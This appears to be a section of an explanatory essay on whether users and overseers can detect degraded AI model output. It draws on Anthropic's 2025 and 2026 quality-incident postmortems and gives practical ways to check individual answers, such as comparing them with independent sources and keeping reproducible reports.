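Users noticed the problems before Anthropic identified them. Their complaints rose sharply on August 29, but the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change. Its own evaluations had missed the decline. Anthropic says they weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The three faults had different symptoms, which produced what the company called a "confusing mix of reports" (quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025).

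The fault that produced stray characters lasted eight days before engineers reversed the change that caused it. The routing fault lasted 30 days before they corrected it, and the correction took two more weeks to reach every platform. This fits the idea that visible symptoms speed up detection, but the comparison is weak because the routing fault affected very few requests for most of its first 24 days, which also made it harder to notice. The third fault had no symptom as obvious as stray characters, and engineers reversed the change behind it for one model, Claude Haiku 3.5, after about ten days.

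Anthropic responded with checks for unexpected characters, which would catch the second fault but not a fluent wrong answer. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and began running them continuously on the systems that serve users. Testing only a healthy server would miss faults on other servers that handle some users' requests.

In its public incident report *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it "identify and isolate these bugs". Users did notice the problems, but it took many of them to make the pattern clear, and engineers had to work out what it meant.

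### Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problem to three product changes. The model weights were unaffected, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) also notes.

On March 4, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to shorten users' waits. People soon reported that the tool seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on April 7. A message in the product had announced the change, which may have led some people to look for a decline. That makes their reports weaker evidence that users would notice one unprompted.

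The second change is a better test, because nobody intended its effect. From March 26, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the model no longer had a record of why it had made earlier choices. Users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose tools oddly. Some also reached their usage limits too quickly, which Anthropic thinks had the same cause. Such a side effect can reveal a fault even if every answer reads well.

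The bug had passed code reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of which hid the bug in most sessions, made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on April 10.

The third change, made on April 16, was an instruction for the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in its final answer. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of internal testing. After users complained, it ran a broader set of evaluations. Performance fell by 3% on one of them, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

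Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It credits the fixes to people who used the feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

### How much credit the users deserve

Both incidents give some reason for optimism about human oversight. Users noticed declines that Anthropic's tests had missed, and the symptoms they described during the reasoning bug matched its cause. But they had an advantage over the people in the trust experiments, because programmers can run the code they receive. This gives them the kind of feedback that Jones and colleagues' participants learned from when they came to distrust a bad assistant. Someone who asks a chatbot about history may never find out that the answer was wrong.

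Users noticed slowly, and mostly as a group, which is a reason not to rely on them. People also complain about undamaged models, so one complaint is weak evidence. By Şenol's formula, even someone who could tell whether each answer was right would need hundreds of answers to detect a small drop in accuracy. Thousands of users can reach that number in minutes, but they need a way to report failures, and someone has to compare the reports.

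The incidents are also a biased sample, because a fault that nobody notices never gets a public postmortem. They show that users can detect a decline, but not what share of declines they detect. The faults also affected a popular service with many experienced users. A small company running its own compressed model for a few dozen employees would have far fewer people to notice a fault.

### What one reader can check

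The best-supported way to check a single answer is to compare its important details with a source that doesn't depend on the model. Looking up Australia's capital shows that "Sydney" is wrong, however fluent the sentence is. A reader can also redo the multiplication in a word problem, run a program on a case with a known result, or compare the device named in a smart-home command with the one in the request. Damaged models have made all these kinds of errors in output that otherwise looked normal.

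The overseer should check important answers even if nothing seems wrong. Incoherence is a good reason to check an answer, but waiting for it means accepting most fluent errors. A long or confident explanation isn't a reason to skip the check. In the experiments, longer explanations raised people's confidence without making them better at judging answers, so asking the model to explain itself helps only if the overseer verifies the steps.

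Writing down one's own answer first may help, but it isn't enough. All of Jones and colleagues' participants did so, and many still let a bad assistant change their minds. Overruling the model on instinct isn't reliable either. It had a 33% success rate in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, so doubt is more useful as a reason to look something up.

Asking the same question again in a new session can expose an intermittent fault like the one that dropped Claude's most likely token. If the two answers conflict, at least one needs checking. But permanent damage can produce the same mistake every time, and intact models sometimes change their answers too, so neither matching nor conflicting answers prove whether the model is damaged.

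A second model can help if it doesn't share the damage, but how much it helps depends on the prompt. Park and colleagues had models look for flaws in the same explanations that people had read. The models caught 31% of the skipped steps when asked generally about errors and 79% when the prompt listed the possible kinds of error, with a 20% false alarm rate in both cases. When the prompt asked specifically about missing steps, they caught 90% but also flagged half of the flawless explanations. These models were checking reasoning about images, so the numbers may not carry over to factual questions, where the second model also has to know the answer.

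An overseer who finds an error can't tell from that one answer whether the model is damaged, because intact models make mistakes too. If the overseer saves the exact prompt, the reply and the time, an engineer can run the same request on a copy known to be intact. In the Claude Code case, the fixes came from reports that engineers could reproduce.
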